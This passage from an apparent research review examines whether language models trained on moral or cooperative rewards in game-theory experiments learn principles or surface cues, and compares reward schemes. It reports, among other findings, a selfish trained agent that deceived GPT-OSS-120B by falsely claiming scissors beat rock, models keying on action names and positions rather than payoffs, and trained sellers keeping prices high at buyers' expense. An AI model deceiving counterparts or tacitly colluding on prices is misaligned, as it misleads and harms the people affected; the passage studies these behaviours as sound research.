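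| Rows and columns reversed, new names | Lower number | The selfish model chose to cooperate as often as it had defected before |

None of these changes alters the game, so a model that chose its move from the payoffs would have behaved the same way each time.

The models failed most clearly when the action names were swapped. The selfish model had learned to answer "action2", which meant defecting in training but cooperating after the swap. It kept answering "action2" and so appeared very moral, while the models trained on moral rewards appeared less so. The cooperative move was still in the first row, so the familiar name influenced the models more than the action's position or payoffs did.

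Position mattered more when the names were unfamiliar. When the researchers reversed both rows and columns, the selfish model became more cooperative than the utilitarian and deontological ones. Reversing the rows alone did not change the models' choices, which suggests that they did not rely only on row order. They do not seem to have relied only on the numbers in the names either, since reversing the whole table should then have made no difference. They probably combined several clues and changed their choices only when enough of them were reversed. The order in which the text mentioned the two names cannot have been one of these clues, because the researchers randomised it throughout.

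Names and positions can explain every successful transfer in these tests, and when they conflicted strongly enough with the payoffs, the models followed them instead of the payoffs. Tennant and colleagues conclude that the models may have attached a meaning to the relative order of the moves in the matrix. The tests do not prove that the models ignored payoffs completely.

### A dirty flat and a game without rules

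Other prompts changed the format. One described the prisoner's dilemma in sentences instead of a table and replaced "another agent" with "a friend". The trained models played much as they did with the table. The description kept the payoffs but also their order, beginning with what happens if both players choose "action3".

Another prompt told a story about two friends sharing a flat, with no points involved. "Action3" meant cleaning the flat and "action4" meant waiting for the flatmate to do it. The original model, which could not give legal answers to the table, could answer this prompt. The trained models' choices were closer to random, although the selfish model still leaned towards waiting and the two moral models towards cleaning. This is the study's best evidence for something like a value, because cleaning together is recognisably cooperative and the prompt does not resemble a payoff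 matrix. But the effect was weak, and cleaning again came first and had the lower number. Swapping the two options would show whether the models were responding to the story or to the number.

The researchers also asked the models to play a "Prisoner's Dilemma" with its traditional payoffs, but the prompt never explains which action is cooperation. A model that leans towards "cooperating" here is only choosing "action3" more often, and that choice has no moral content unless the model assumes that the lower number is the cooperative action.

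The last three prompts had no payoffs. The shortest asked the model to choose one of the two actions, and many of the trained models answered with something else. When the prompt mentioned a game with another agent, most models chose one of the two actions in over 80% of their answers. The deontological model usually chose the first. The researchers accept that it may simply have learned to pick the first of any two numbered actions.

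One of these prompts also mentioned the other agent's last move. The deontological and utilitarian models answered "cooperation" with "cooperation" more often than chance. The selfish model answered "defection" with "defection" more often than chance, but it also "defected" against cooperators. Tennant and colleagues see this as a possible sign that selfish motives spread from one situation to another. However, a model that always answered "action4" would produce both of the selfish model's results, and one that always answered "action3" would seem to reciprocate cooperation. The responses to these prompts show that a few thousand games changed the model's answers outside the training task, but not that its motives changed.

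### Written dilemmas instead of matrices

*MoralReason*, by Zhiyu An and Wan Du, criticises the matrix-game tests because their training and test situations are so similar. It instead proposes training on written moral dilemmas and rewarding a model's reasoning as well as its choice.

An and Du took 680 two-option dilemmas from an existing collection, choosing those on which human annotators had disagreed. In one, a soldier finds a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again, and can either kill him or refuse. An and Du used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rather than people to decide what each moral theory requires. They asked it to reason as a utilitarian, as a deontologist and as a virtue ethicist, and recorded which option it chose each time. In the soldier's dilemma, the utilitarian answer was to kill the enemy and the other two were to refuse.

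The three theories disagreed in 171 dilemmas. An and Du used the first 119 for training and the last 50 for testing. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion parameters, for each theory. An answer earned 3 points for choosing the option the theory favoured, lost 1 point for choosing the other option and lost 3 if the choice was unclear. Using words associated with the theory earned up to 2 more points. A wrong choice that used these words therefore scored at most 1 point, less than the 3 points for a right choice without them.

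The training method generates four answers to each dilemma and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. If all four answers choose the same option, they differ only in their vocabulary score, so the model learns only which words to use.

On the 50 test dilemmas, the scores for the three theories add up to 1. Utilitarian training raised the utilitarian score from 0.207 to 0.964, and deontological training raised the deontological score from 0.207 to 0.657. Virtue training did not raise the virtue score above its original 0.586.

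*MoralReason* calculates these scores by applying a softmax to the rates at which the model agrees with each theory, so they are not the share of dilemmas in which it chose the utilitarian or deontological option. A softmax can greatly exaggerate small differences, especially when a parameter called the temperature is low. The utilitarian model scored 0.964 for utilitarianism and 0.014 for deontology. Since rates of agreement cannot differ by more than 100 percentage points, the temperature must have been below about 0.24. If it was the same for all the models, the deontological model agreed with deontology at most 21 percentage points more often than with utilitarianism, a difference of about 11 of the 50 dilemmas. At a temperature of 0.1, the difference would be 9 points.

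An and Du also reported each model's best score during training, measured on the same 50 dilemmas. The deontological model peaked halfway through training and then declined, so its result may be partly due to chance. Using a separate set of dilemmas to choose when to stop training would have avoided this.

The order of the options could matter here too. In the evaluation data, the first option is the deontological choice in 75% of cases, the virtuous choice in 72% and the utilitarian choice in 59%. A model that always chose the second option would agree most with utilitarianism, then virtue, then deontology, and the utilitarian model's scores have the same order. But a model that always chose the first option would agree with virtue almost as often as with deontology, and the deontological model scored only 0.079 for virtue. A tendency to choose by position might therefore explain part of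 the utilitarian result but not the deontological one. Retesting each dilemma with its options reversed would help to settle this.

*MoralReason* calls its test dilemmas "out-of-distribution" because none appeared in training, but they come from the same collection as the training dilemmas, have the same two-option format, and were labelled by the same language model. So its criticism of the matrix games also applies to its own test, in a milder form. Its test is still harder in one respect, because each dilemma has a different story and no single answer fits them all.

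Both studies would benefit from more varied prompts, because a model can appear to hold a principle under only some wordings of a question. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) retested an earlier finding that one OpenAI model gave few utilitarian answers to the trolley problem, in which a person can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The rate was low because the prompt asked for advice, which triggered refusals. When the prompt asked whether diverting the trolley was morally permissible, all four models tested moved to utilitarian answers.

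### Training that a fixed answer cannot satisfy

A designer who wants a model to learn a principle can vary the training games so that no action's name or position always marks the right choice. *GIFT* (2026) does this for models that learn to play matrix games strategically, without moral rewards. The program randomly multiplies all payoffs by −1 or leaves them alone, shifts them by 100 in either direction, and presents the games in several wordings.

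Multiplying the payoffs by −1 changes which move is better. In the prisoner's dilemma from the fine-tuning experiment, mutual cooperation would then give each player −3 and mutual defection −1. A lone defector would get −4 and a lone cooperator 0. A selfish player should then cooperate, and a utilitarian should defect. The utilitarian model could not have succeeded in such training by always choosing the first move.

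Adding 100 to every payoff leaves the best selfish and utilitarian moves unchanged, but the equality reward would barely discourage exploitation, which would score 0.98 instead of 0. Designers therefore need to check which payoff changes preserve the moral principle they want to teach.

Language models can react even to changes that should make no difference, such as the scale of the payoffs. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) analysed 12,000 pairings in five languages and found that scale affected how much models cooperated, and that the size of the effect depended on the model and the language. The test by Tennant and colleagues could not detect this because all five of its matrices use whole numbers from 0 to 4.

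Another approach is to look for a general preference inside the model. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a direction in a model's internal activity that researchers can strengthen or weaken while it plays. Strengthening it increased cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. It also changed the model's choices in a stag hunt with different names for the moves, so the direction represents more than the word "defect". However, the model chose to hunt the hare more often, which is the less cooperative choice, and the direction gave hardly any control over choices in Bach or Stravinsky. The model had no training on moral rewards, but the same method could show whether such training changes anything more general than a preference for certain names.

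Other kinds of training have produced behaviour that varies with the payoffs or spreads beyond the training task. The moral model in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, which was trained on computed choices, cooperated less in some games than in others. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) fine-tuned models on written principles using only examples about harassment and illegal activity. The models also became safer in categories removed from the training data, and one trained on consequentialist principles agreed more with consequentialist statements than with deontological ones. How far the training spread depended on the principles and examples used.

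The closest follow-up to the matrix-game experiment is *Pedagogical Games*, which trained language models on moral rewards in numerical games that contained no moral language. Harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments fell by up to 35%. This happened only when the models trained on repeated public goods games whose complexity suited their abilities. Two-player reciprocity games, the kind Tennant and colleagues used, did not have this effect.

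One possible reason is that a group game has no single opponent whose last move the model can copy, so the model has to learn something less tied to the format. Another is that group games provide more varied prompts. To separate these explanations, researchers could train one model on two-player games with randomised names, positions and payoffs, and another on public goods games that always look the same.

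## Training a language model on choices computed from a moral utility function

A designer can also train an agent without rewards or trial and error. Given a formula for how much the agent should value each outcome, a program can compute the best choice in hundreds of different games, and a language model can learn to imitate those choices. Wei Lu, Amit Dhanda, Daniel Chen and Christian Hansen tried this in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Their moral model cooperated with cooperators and defected against defectors in most prisoner's dilemmas. But under the same formula, the best choice for two competing sellers would be to keep their prices high.

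### What if everyone acted alike?

The formula comes from economics. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, asked which preferences would survive if evolution favoured people with high payoffs, and arrived at a mixture of selfishness and morality:

utility = (1 − κ) × own payoff against the opponent's actual strategy + κ × own payoff if the opponent used the same strategy as the agent

The degree of morality, κ, ranges from 0, where the agent is selfish, to 1, where it does whatever would bring it the highest payoff if everyone did the same. Fosgerau and Weibull (2026), in *Moral Consumers and the Environment*, stress that κ is a preference and not a belief. The agent judges a strategy by what would happen if others adopted it too, without expecting them to do so.

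In the 3/0/4/1 prisoner's dilemma, the agent's utilities are:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 3κ |
| Agent defects | 4 − 3κ | 1 |

Cooperating is better in both columns once κ exceeds 1/3. An agent that cares about its opponent's payoff also needs a weight of one third to cooperate in this game, but the two principles can disagree in other games. In the version of Chicken where one-sided defection brings the highest total payoff, a utilitarian should defect against a reliable cooperator. But an agent with κ above 1/2 that chooses between the two pure moves always cooperates, because both players would get nothing if both defected.

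For larger groups, Fosgerau and Weibull imagine that each of the other players switches to the agent's strategy with probability κ. In the public goods game, contributing costs the agent 1 − r/n. In the thought experiment it also brings κ(n − 1) further contributions on average, each worth r/n to the agent. Contributing is therefore better when

κ > (n − r) / (r(n − 1))

This is also the weight that an altruist must put on the others' total payoff, because its contribution gives each of them r/n points, the same amount that a Kantian agent would get if each of them contributed. With r = 1.5 and κ = 0.5, the value Lu and colleagues chose, an agent should contribute in a pair, be indifferent in a group of three and free ride in any larger group.

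*From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) points out that, by Alger and Weibull's theorem, evolution leads to a κ of 0 when players meet at random. A designer who kept copying the highest earners in a randomly mixing population should therefore expect the moral term to disappear. Morality can survive if similar players tend to meet each other.

### Four hundred worked examples

Lu and colleagues used sequential prisoner's dilemmas, in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. A strategy specifies what to do when moving first, how to answer cooperation and how to answer defection. The agent chooses all three before it knows its role, and both roles are equally likely.

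The researchers wrote 400 examples for a selfish model and 400 for a moral one, each with different payoffs. They computed the best strategy by assuming that other players cooperate 33% of the time when moving first, 28% after cooperation and 11% after defection. These were the average guesses of 112 people in an earlier experiment. Each example contains a description of the agent's aims, a game, and a worked calculation that ends in the answer. Supervised fine-tuning makes the model more likely to produce such text, so the model never plays a game or receives a reward during training.

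One published example gives each player 81 points for mutual cooperation and 38 for mutual defection. A lone defector gets 90 and a lone cooperator 34. Under the assumed beliefs, four of the possible strategies compare as follows:

| Strategy | Expected own payoff | Own payoff if both use it | Utility at κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate first, then copy when moving second | 49.7 | 81 | 65.3 |
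| Always cooperate | 48.3 | 81 | 64.7 |
| Cooperate first, defect when moving second | 51.2 | 62 | 56.6 |
| Always defect | 49.4 | 38 | 43.7 |

The selfish model learns the third strategy, and the moral model learns the first. If both players cooperate when moving first, neither has to respond to a defection, so cooperating with a defector adds nothing to the moral term and reduces the agent's points. The agent therefore has a definite reason to retaliate under this formula, unlike under the deontological penalty of Tennant and colleagues.

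In about 80% of the examples, the best answer differed from the one an altruist or an inequality-averse agent would give. The printed template for the moral explanations seems to contain an error, because one of its rules would lead to cooperation with a defector in this example. The trained model rarely did this, which suggests that the final answers in the training data were correct.

### Behaviour after training

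The researchers tested the models on six versions each of three games. In the trust game, one player can invest points with another, who then returns a share or keeps everything. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes an equal or unequal split, and if the other rejects an unequal one, both get only 10 points. The table also shows the people from the earlier experiment:

| | People | Untrained GPT-4o | Selfish model | Moral model |
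|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates when moving first | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Cooperates after cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Cooperates after defection | 6% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Returns a share in the trust game | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Accepts an unequal split | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |
| Fitted κ | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Fitted guilt | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.44 |

Untrained GPT-4o already cooperated with cooperators, whatever the payoffs, so moral training changed its average behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma very little. The difference appeared in a single test game, where the two players earned 100 points in total when one exploited the other, but only 90 when both cooperated. Because roles are random, a rule under which one player exploits the other would give each player 50 points on average instead of 45. In this game, the moral model cooperated with a cooperator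 only 32% of the time, compared with 90% for the untrained model. A variant trained without a description of its identity always defected first and cooperated after a defection, the strategy the formula ranks highest by a small margin. These results are the study's best evidence that training made the model sensitive to payoffs.

In all six prisoner's dilemmas, the selfish model cooperated when moving first and defected when moving second. Under the beliefs used in training, cooperating first is the better choice in only one of the six. Lu and colleagues suggest that too many training examples rewarded a cooperative first move. The model may have learned a fixed answer, as Gemma may have learned to pick "action1" in the experiment by Tennant and colleagues.

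The training transferred poorly to the other two games. A selfish player should never return anything in a single trust game, but the selfish model returned something 55% of the time. This result is hard to interpret because the printed instructions for that game contradict themselves about which first move ends it. In the ultimatum game, accepting every offer is the best choice under both formulas, since even the lowest offer was worth 15 points and rejection gave only 10. The selfish model rejected every 15-point offer, and the moral model rejected 98% of them.

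The last two rows of the table summarise behaviour in all three games. Lu and colleagues estimated the values of κ and "guilt" that best explain each model's choices. Guilt is the utility an agent loses for each point by which it is ahead. The moral model's κ of 0.41 is close to the intended 0.5, but its guilt differs from the intended 0. Both values should be 0 for the selfish model, but its κ rose instead of falling. The researchers treat these numbers as descriptions of behaviour, not measurements of the models' preferences.

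They also asked the models to rate, out of 100, their willingness to buy a self-driving car that sacrifices its passengers to save more people. The moral model's rating was nearly the same with a relative on board (66) as with a colleague (67). Untrained GPT-4o gave similar ratings (66 and 71). The selfish model's rating fell from 87.5 with a colleague to 20 with a relative, but it also gave 0 to the car that would protect the relative, so the drop does not show selfishness.

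More surprisingly, the score on a test of resistance to prompts designed to elicit harmful answers rose from 0.22 to 0.84 after fine-tuning. The paper reports this for "the fine-tuned model" without specifying which one, and if the selfish model improved as much, the moral principle was not the cause.

### What imitation gains and loses

Imitation needs little data. Lu and colleagues used 400 examples, each with its own payoffs, whereas Tennant and colleagues trained Gemma on 5,000 games with one payoff matrix. A model trained by imitation also does not have to discover cooperation by chance or learn alongside an opponent that keeps changing.

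Prompting would cost even less than training, but it was less effective at making GPT-4o selfish. When the researchers told the model without this training to earn as many points as possible for itself, it still cooperated almost every time the other player had cooperated. The prompt was simple and allowed only a very short answer, so a more detailed prompt or room to reason might have worked better.

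The main drawback is that the program fixes the agent's beliefs before training. Suppose mutual cooperation brings 60 points, mutual defection 25, exploiting a cooperator 90 and being exploited 10. With κ at 0.5 and only a third of first movers expected to cooperate, the agent's best reply to cooperation under the formula is to cooperate. If more than two thirds of them cooperate, its best reply is to exploit them, because the temptation arises more often. The low estimate in the training data therefore makes the model more cooperative among cooperators than its utility function prescribes.

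The trained moral model did not adopt that estimate either, although it copied the strategy that the estimate justified. When asked, it predicted that 85% of other players would cooperate first, far above the 33% in its examples.

A model trained this way also isn't trained on retaliation over several rounds, since every example is a single game. A prompt can describe an opponent's past behaviour, but the training examples don't show the model how to respond to it. Researchers could vary the assumed beliefs across examples and state them in the prompt, so that the model learns how its answer should depend on them.

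### Two sellers and their prices

Lu and colleagues then had pairs of models compete as sellers of similar products for 300 rounds. Each unit cost 1 to produce, and buyers could choose either seller or buy nothing. Two selfish sellers who considered only the current round would charge 1.47, the Nash equilibrium price. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge 1.93. One prompt emphasised protecting long-run profit, and the other encouraged experiments and mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. These are the average prices over the last 20 rounds of three runs:

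| Pair | Prompt to protect profit | Prompt to experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Two untrained models | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Two selfish models | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Two moral models | 1.64 | 1.44 |
| Moral model facing a selfish one | 1.68 | 1.49 |
| Selfish model facing a moral one | 1.66 | 1.48 |

The moral pair charged the least under both prompts, and its price changed less between prompts than the untrained or selfish pair's did. With only three runs per condition, a four-cent gap between the moral and selfish pairs could be due to chance. In the mixed pair, the moral model tended to settle on a price and keep it, which let the selfish model charge slightly less and earn more.

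Lu and colleagues consider a price below 1.47 consistent with Kantian preferences, but their formula implies a price above that. A seller with κ = 0.5 gives half the weight to the profit it would make if both sellers charged the same price, and that profit is highest at the monopoly price. Solving the study's demand equation for two such sellers gives a price of 1.71, which rises to 1.93 when κ = 1. The moral models may have charged less because GPT-4o's earlier training linked morality with fair prices, or because they did not apply the formula to this task.

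### Who counts as everyone

A high price is cooperative for the sellers, who both earn more if neither undercuts the other. Their customers pay for it. The demand equation also gives the buyers' surplus, the difference between what the products are worth to them and what they pay:

| Price charged by both sellers | Sellers' joint profit | Buyers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (production cost) | 0 | 117.6 | 117.6 |
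| 1.47 (selfish sellers) | 44.6 | 71.5 | 116.1 |
| 1.71 (κ = 0.5) | 61.4 | 49.9 | 111.3 |
| 1.93 (κ = 1, or a monopolist) | 67.5 | 32.7 | 100.2 |

The study's charts label 44.6 and 67.5 as one seller's profit, but its formula gives these figures as the combined profit of both sellers. Replacing selfish sellers with sellers whose κ is 0.5 raises sellers' profits by 16.8 and leaves buyers 21.6 worse off.

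The formula leaves out this loss because both of its terms contain only the agent's own payoff. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) makes the same point about a related concept, Kantian equilibrium, in which each player still maximises her own payoff. A seller who asks what would happen if everyone acted alike is considering only the other seller's actions and her own.

The rewards of Tennant and colleagues would have the same fault here. The utilitarian reward, summed over the two sellers, is highest at the monopoly price. If "cooperate" meant keeping prices high, a seller would receive the kindness reward for doing so and the deontological penalty for undercutting a competitor that had kept its price high.

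In Fosgerau and Weibull's model, by contrast, everyone shares the environmental cost of each purchase, so a consumer who imagines others buying the same product takes the whole population's harm into account. Sellers would similarly take buyers into account if they had to choose a price before knowing whether they would sell or buy, as players do in the sequential prisoner's dilemma. A seller with κ at 1 would then maximise the total in the last column and charge 1.00. By that standard, the moral models' price of 1.44 was better than the 1.71 their formula gives.

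## Summed rewards and reciprocity against selfish language models

In the 2023 simulations of paired agents, utilitarian agents cooperated with each other but let selfish agents exploit them. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found the same weakness in language models trained on the sum of both players' rewards. They also tried Advantage Alignment, a method with no moral reward. Most models trained this way cooperated with each other and retaliated against selfish opponents, but in two of the three games, two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play.

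### Three games

Each game lasts ten rounds with the same partner. The first game is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The prompt labels the moves A and B and doesn't name the game.

In Split No-Comm, two agents divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls in every round. An item is worth either 1 or 10 points to an agent, and both agents can see both sets of values. Each agent states how many of each item it wants. If the two requests for an item add up to more than ten, the program divides the ten in proportion to the requests. The pair earns the most if each agent leaves the other agent the items that agent values more, but in a single round an agent never loses by asking for everything.

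Trust-and-Split has only ten coins, and the agents don't know each other's values. Each agent gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points and the other values it at 1, so they have to talk to find out who should get the coins. Each sends one message before making its request, and the program reveals the hands and requests after the round, which exposes any lies.

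### GRPO and three training schemes

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a policy-gradient method that compares each of a model's attempts with the average result of the others, whereas PPO uses a predicted result. If four attempts score 20, 14, 12 and 10, the other three average 12, so the first has an advantage of +8 and training makes its moves more likely. Piche and colleagues compare games that share the same random events, such as the same hands. They credit each move with the discounted points from that round onwards, so a defection that provokes retaliation gets less credit.

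They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with about seven billion parameters, in three ways. In selfish training, each agent's advantage depends only on its own points. In summed-reward training, it depends on the sum of both agents' points, which is the same as the utilitarian reward. Advantage Alignment uses each agent's own points but changes how much credit a move receives.

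Selfish training produced greedy agents in all three games, and did so again when the researchers repeated it with Llama and Gemma models. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models started with a tendency to cooperate and lost it during training. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other their hands honestly but then asked for all the coins.

### How Advantage Alignment leads to reciprocity

Selfish training treats the opponent as a fixed part of the environment. Opponent-shaping methods account for how the opponent adapts to the agent's treatment of it. The first, LOLA, simulates the opponent's next learning step and works out how the agent's behaviour would change it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that LOLA's developers were surprised when their agents rediscovered tit-for-tat. But the computation LOLA needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for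 a language model.

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) replaced the simulation with a simpler assumption, that the opponent tends to choose moves that bring it a high return over the rest of the game. Suppose the opponent cooperates in round 1 and the agent benefits. The opponent's return from that move includes its points in later rounds, which depend partly on the agent. The agent can therefore encourage such cooperation by treating the opponent well later, which raises that return. If the opponent's move harmed the agent, the agent can discourage it by treating the opponent badly later, which lowers the return.

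The formula puts this reasoning into the credit for each move:

Cₜ = Aₜ + βγBₜ × (γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + … )

Here Cₜ is the credit for the agent's move in round t, Aₜ is the agent's own advantage in that round, and Bₜ is the opponent's. The bracket sums the agent's advantages in all earlier rounds, with the discount factor γ giving less weight to older ones. β sets the strength of the added term. If β is 0, only Aₜ remains and the training is selfish.

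For the prisoner's dilemma, Piche and colleagues set β to 0.5 and γ to 0.9. Suppose cooperating in round 2 has an advantage of −0.2 for the agent and +1 for the opponent. If round 1 went well for the agent, with an advantage of +1, the credit for cooperating is −0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.205, and training makes cooperation more likely. If that advantage was −1 instead, the credit is −0.605, and training makes cooperation less likely.

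The added term acts as a weight on the opponent's payoff that depends on the opponent's past behaviour. In the example, the weight is +0.405 after the opponent treats the agent well and −0.405 after the opponent treats it badly, whereas under a summed reward the weight is always 1. The agent helps or harms the opponent to influence the opponent's behaviour, and does not value the opponent's points for their own sake.

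Duque and colleagues prove that the added term is zero at a Nash equilibrium, because no move played there has an advantage over the others. The method therefore keeps the game's existing equilibria, as potential-based reward shaping does. These include mutual defection, and the formula does not help agents leave it once they have settled there. To keep play more varied, Piche and colleagues trained the agents against older versions of themselves in half of the games. Without these older opponents, the agents in Split No-Comm ended up greedy.

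The method also needs tuning. Doubling all payoffs doubles Aₜ but quadruples the added term, because that term multiplies two advantages. Piche and colleagues scaled the payoffs down and chose a different β for each game. When β was too large, agents could gain credit by doing badly, since the product of two negative advantages is positive. Like the utilitarian reward, the method requires both players' payoffs during training, although the trained agent can play without them.

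### Who cooperates with whom

In the prisoner's dilemma, Advantage Alignment agents averaged 2.96 points a round with each other, close to the 3 points for constant mutual cooperation. Without the added term, the average was 1.0. The trained agents also cooperated with a program that always cooperates. Against one that always defects, they lost the first round and then defected too. Over ten rounds against the program that always defects, a tit-for-tat player would average 0.9 points, while an unconditional cooperator would get nothing.

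The other two games gave these average points per round, in the order in which the first column names the agents:

| Pair | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two selfish agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Two cooperators | 127.5 each (calculated) | 49.9 each |
| Cooperator and selfish agent | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
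| Advantage Alignment and selfish agent | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and cooperator | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |

Only Trust-and-Split shows how models trained on summed rewards fare against models trained on selfish rewards, because the cooperators and selfish agents in Split No-Comm are fixed programs.

Summed-reward agents earn almost the maximum of 50 points with each other, but only 17.5 against a selfish agent, which is less than selfish agents earn with each other. Judged by the summed reward, the exploited agent still has no reason to retaliate, because the pair earns 68.1 points in total, compared with 55 for two selfish agents. Duque and colleagues found that small neural networks trained on summed rewards in an earlier negotiation game also earned a lot together but did not learn to retaliate when a selfish agent exploited them.

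The summed-reward agents in Trust-and-Split did even worse than their reward alone would explain. An agent that asked for all the coins when it valued them more than its opponent did, and for none otherwise, would average at least 25 points against any opponent. These agents must therefore have given up coins that they valued more. They had trained only with partners like themselves, so they may have misread a selfish partner's messages.

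Advantage Alignment agents lost little to selfish opponents but earned less with each other than summed-reward agents did. Much of this gap comes from failed training runs. If the two failed runs in Trust-and-Split earned 27.5 points in self-play, the other six must have averaged about 46.

The failures may also explain why these agents seem to exploit cooperators in Trust-and-Split. If the two failed agents took as much from cooperators as selfish agents did, the other six earned about 43 points and their partners about 44. Under the same assumption, the successful agents in Split No-Comm still earned an estimated 131 points and the cooperators 114. The agents therefore seem to have learned to exploit unconditional cooperators somewhat in that game, which makes sense for a self-interested agent because these cooperators never retaliate.

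In the failed runs, the probabilities the model used to generate answers drifted from those used in training, and its language deteriorated. When Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to another model, Olmo3 7B Instruct, all three runs in Trust-and-Split broke down. They had not tuned the settings for that model, so the method might still work on it, but they have shown success only with Qwen-2.5.

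A prompt was not enough to replace the training. When told to play tit-for-tat, the untrained Qwen model did so fairly well in the prisoner's dilemma but did not cooperate reliably in the two negotiation games.

### Which scheme should a designer choose?

As in the 2023 experiment, designers who choose between selfish and summed rewards for Trust-and-Split face a prisoner's dilemma of their own. Two summed-reward agents get 49.9 points each, while a selfish agent gets 50.6 against a summed-reward agent, so the temptation to choose selfish rewards is only 0.7 points. Fear of facing a selfish opponent is a stronger motive, because a designer then loses 10 points by choosing the summed reward.

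Choosing between selfish training and Advantage Alignment is more like a stag hunt. If the other designer uses Advantage Alignment, a designer averages 41.6 points with Advantage Alignment and 30.0 with selfish training. If the other designer uses selfish training, the averages are 26.2 and 27.5. Advantage Alignment therefore earns more on average once about 10% of opponents use it and the rest are selfish.

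Summed-reward agents weaken this incentive. Against them, a selfish agent earns 5.7 points more than an Advantage Alignment agent does. If summed-reward agents outnumbered Advantage Alignment agents by more than about two to one, selfish agents would again earn the most.

A company that controls every agent in a system would still do better with the summed reward, because no outside agents are there to exploit its own. Advantage Alignment is more useful when agents meet opponents that other people have trained.

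### Training an opponent to exploit the reciprocator

Tests against fixed opponents may miss weaknesses that a learning opponent would find. Piche and colleagues therefore trained selfish agents in Trust-and-Split against models that did not change. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model, the selfish agent learned to exploit its opponent after about 50 training steps. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim. A single run against GPT-5 nano gave a similar result. Both models ran with low reasoning effort, so they might have noticed the trick with more.

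Selfish agents trained against Advantage Alignment agents learned to cooperate. The selfish Gemma model never learned to cooperate against tit-for-tat, probably because its training, unlike theirs, gave a move no credit for points earned later. The test doesn't rule out that a cleverer agent could exploit Advantage Alignment agents, and Piche and colleagues offer no worst-case guarantee.

### Partners who change without a shared record

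The study does not test whether reciprocity persists when agents change partners every round. Its agents can handle unfamiliar partners, because they faced selfish and cooperative opponents they had not trained with. But each pair stayed together for ten rounds, long enough for an agent to punish a defection and for its opponent to return to cooperation.

Reciprocity deters exploitation only if partners are likely enough to meet again. Suppose that everyone else plays tit-for-tat, cooperates with strangers and has no record of strangers' past actions. With the payoffs used here, exploiting a partner gains 2 points at once. If the pair stays together, the exploiter must accept 0 points instead of 3 for one round to restore cooperation, a loss worth 2.7 points now at a discount factor of 0.9. If the pair separates first, the exploiter loses nothing. Exploitation therefore yields a net gain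 when the chance of meeting the same partner in the next round is below 2/2.7, or 74%. Pairs would have to last nearly four rounds on average to prevent this, far longer than they do under random pairing among sixteen agents.

The Advantage Alignment formula is also not justified when partners change, because the agent's current move can make an opponent's earlier cooperation worthwhile only if that same opponent benefits from the move. Applying the formula across different partners would encourage the agent to punish one stranger for what another had done.

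A shared record could replace repeated contact, as it does when selfish learners choose partners by reputation. In one experiment in *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), each agent met every other agent once in each role per episode, and reputation alone was enough for the learner to find good responses. With only three agents, though, keeping reputations accurate was easier than it would be in a large population.

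*SODE* (2026) describes a setting that is closer to the missing test. Five language-model agents play ten-round matches in pairs. They see only the current match and anonymous totals of past moves, so they cannot recognise a partner from an earlier match. Researchers could put Advantage Alignment agents into such a group and shorten the matches from ten rounds to one. If the calculation above is right, cooperation should weaken when matches last fewer than about four rounds.

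### Reciprocity with more than two players

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) restricts its reciprocity method to two players, so that an agent can direct its punishment at the opponent who defected. Duque and colleagues extend their formula to more players by replacing the opponent's advantage with the sum of all the other players' advantages. The same formula appears in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026). Because the formula gives every other player the same weight, an agent that has suffered from one free rider has an incentive to harm the cooperators as well.

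The extended formula can still work if the game allows agents to punish individuals. Duque and colleagues tested it in Commons Harvest, in which seven agents can zap each other and pick apples that regrow only when other apples remain nearby. Five copies of the trained agent played with two greedy agents. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a trained exploiter scores 1, the best of ten Advantage Alignment agents averaged 1.63, and the best other method averaged 0.94.

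This agent had learned to guard a bush and zap intruders, which a player in a public goods game cannot do. With a higher β, agents instead left some apples on every bush. They earned the highest total return when playing with each other, but greedy agents could easily exploit them.

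## Large groups of language-model agents

Researchers have tested language models in games with up to 256 players, but they did not first train the models on utilitarian, deontological or other moral rewards, so the results are only indirect evidence about such training. They suggest that a morally trained agent would face three problems in a large group: selection may favour agents that exploit it, retaliation is weak when many agents act at once, and agents may not know who did what.

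### Strategies written as code

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had language models write strategies for three group games. Each game lasts 20 rounds, and in every round each player either cooperates or defects:

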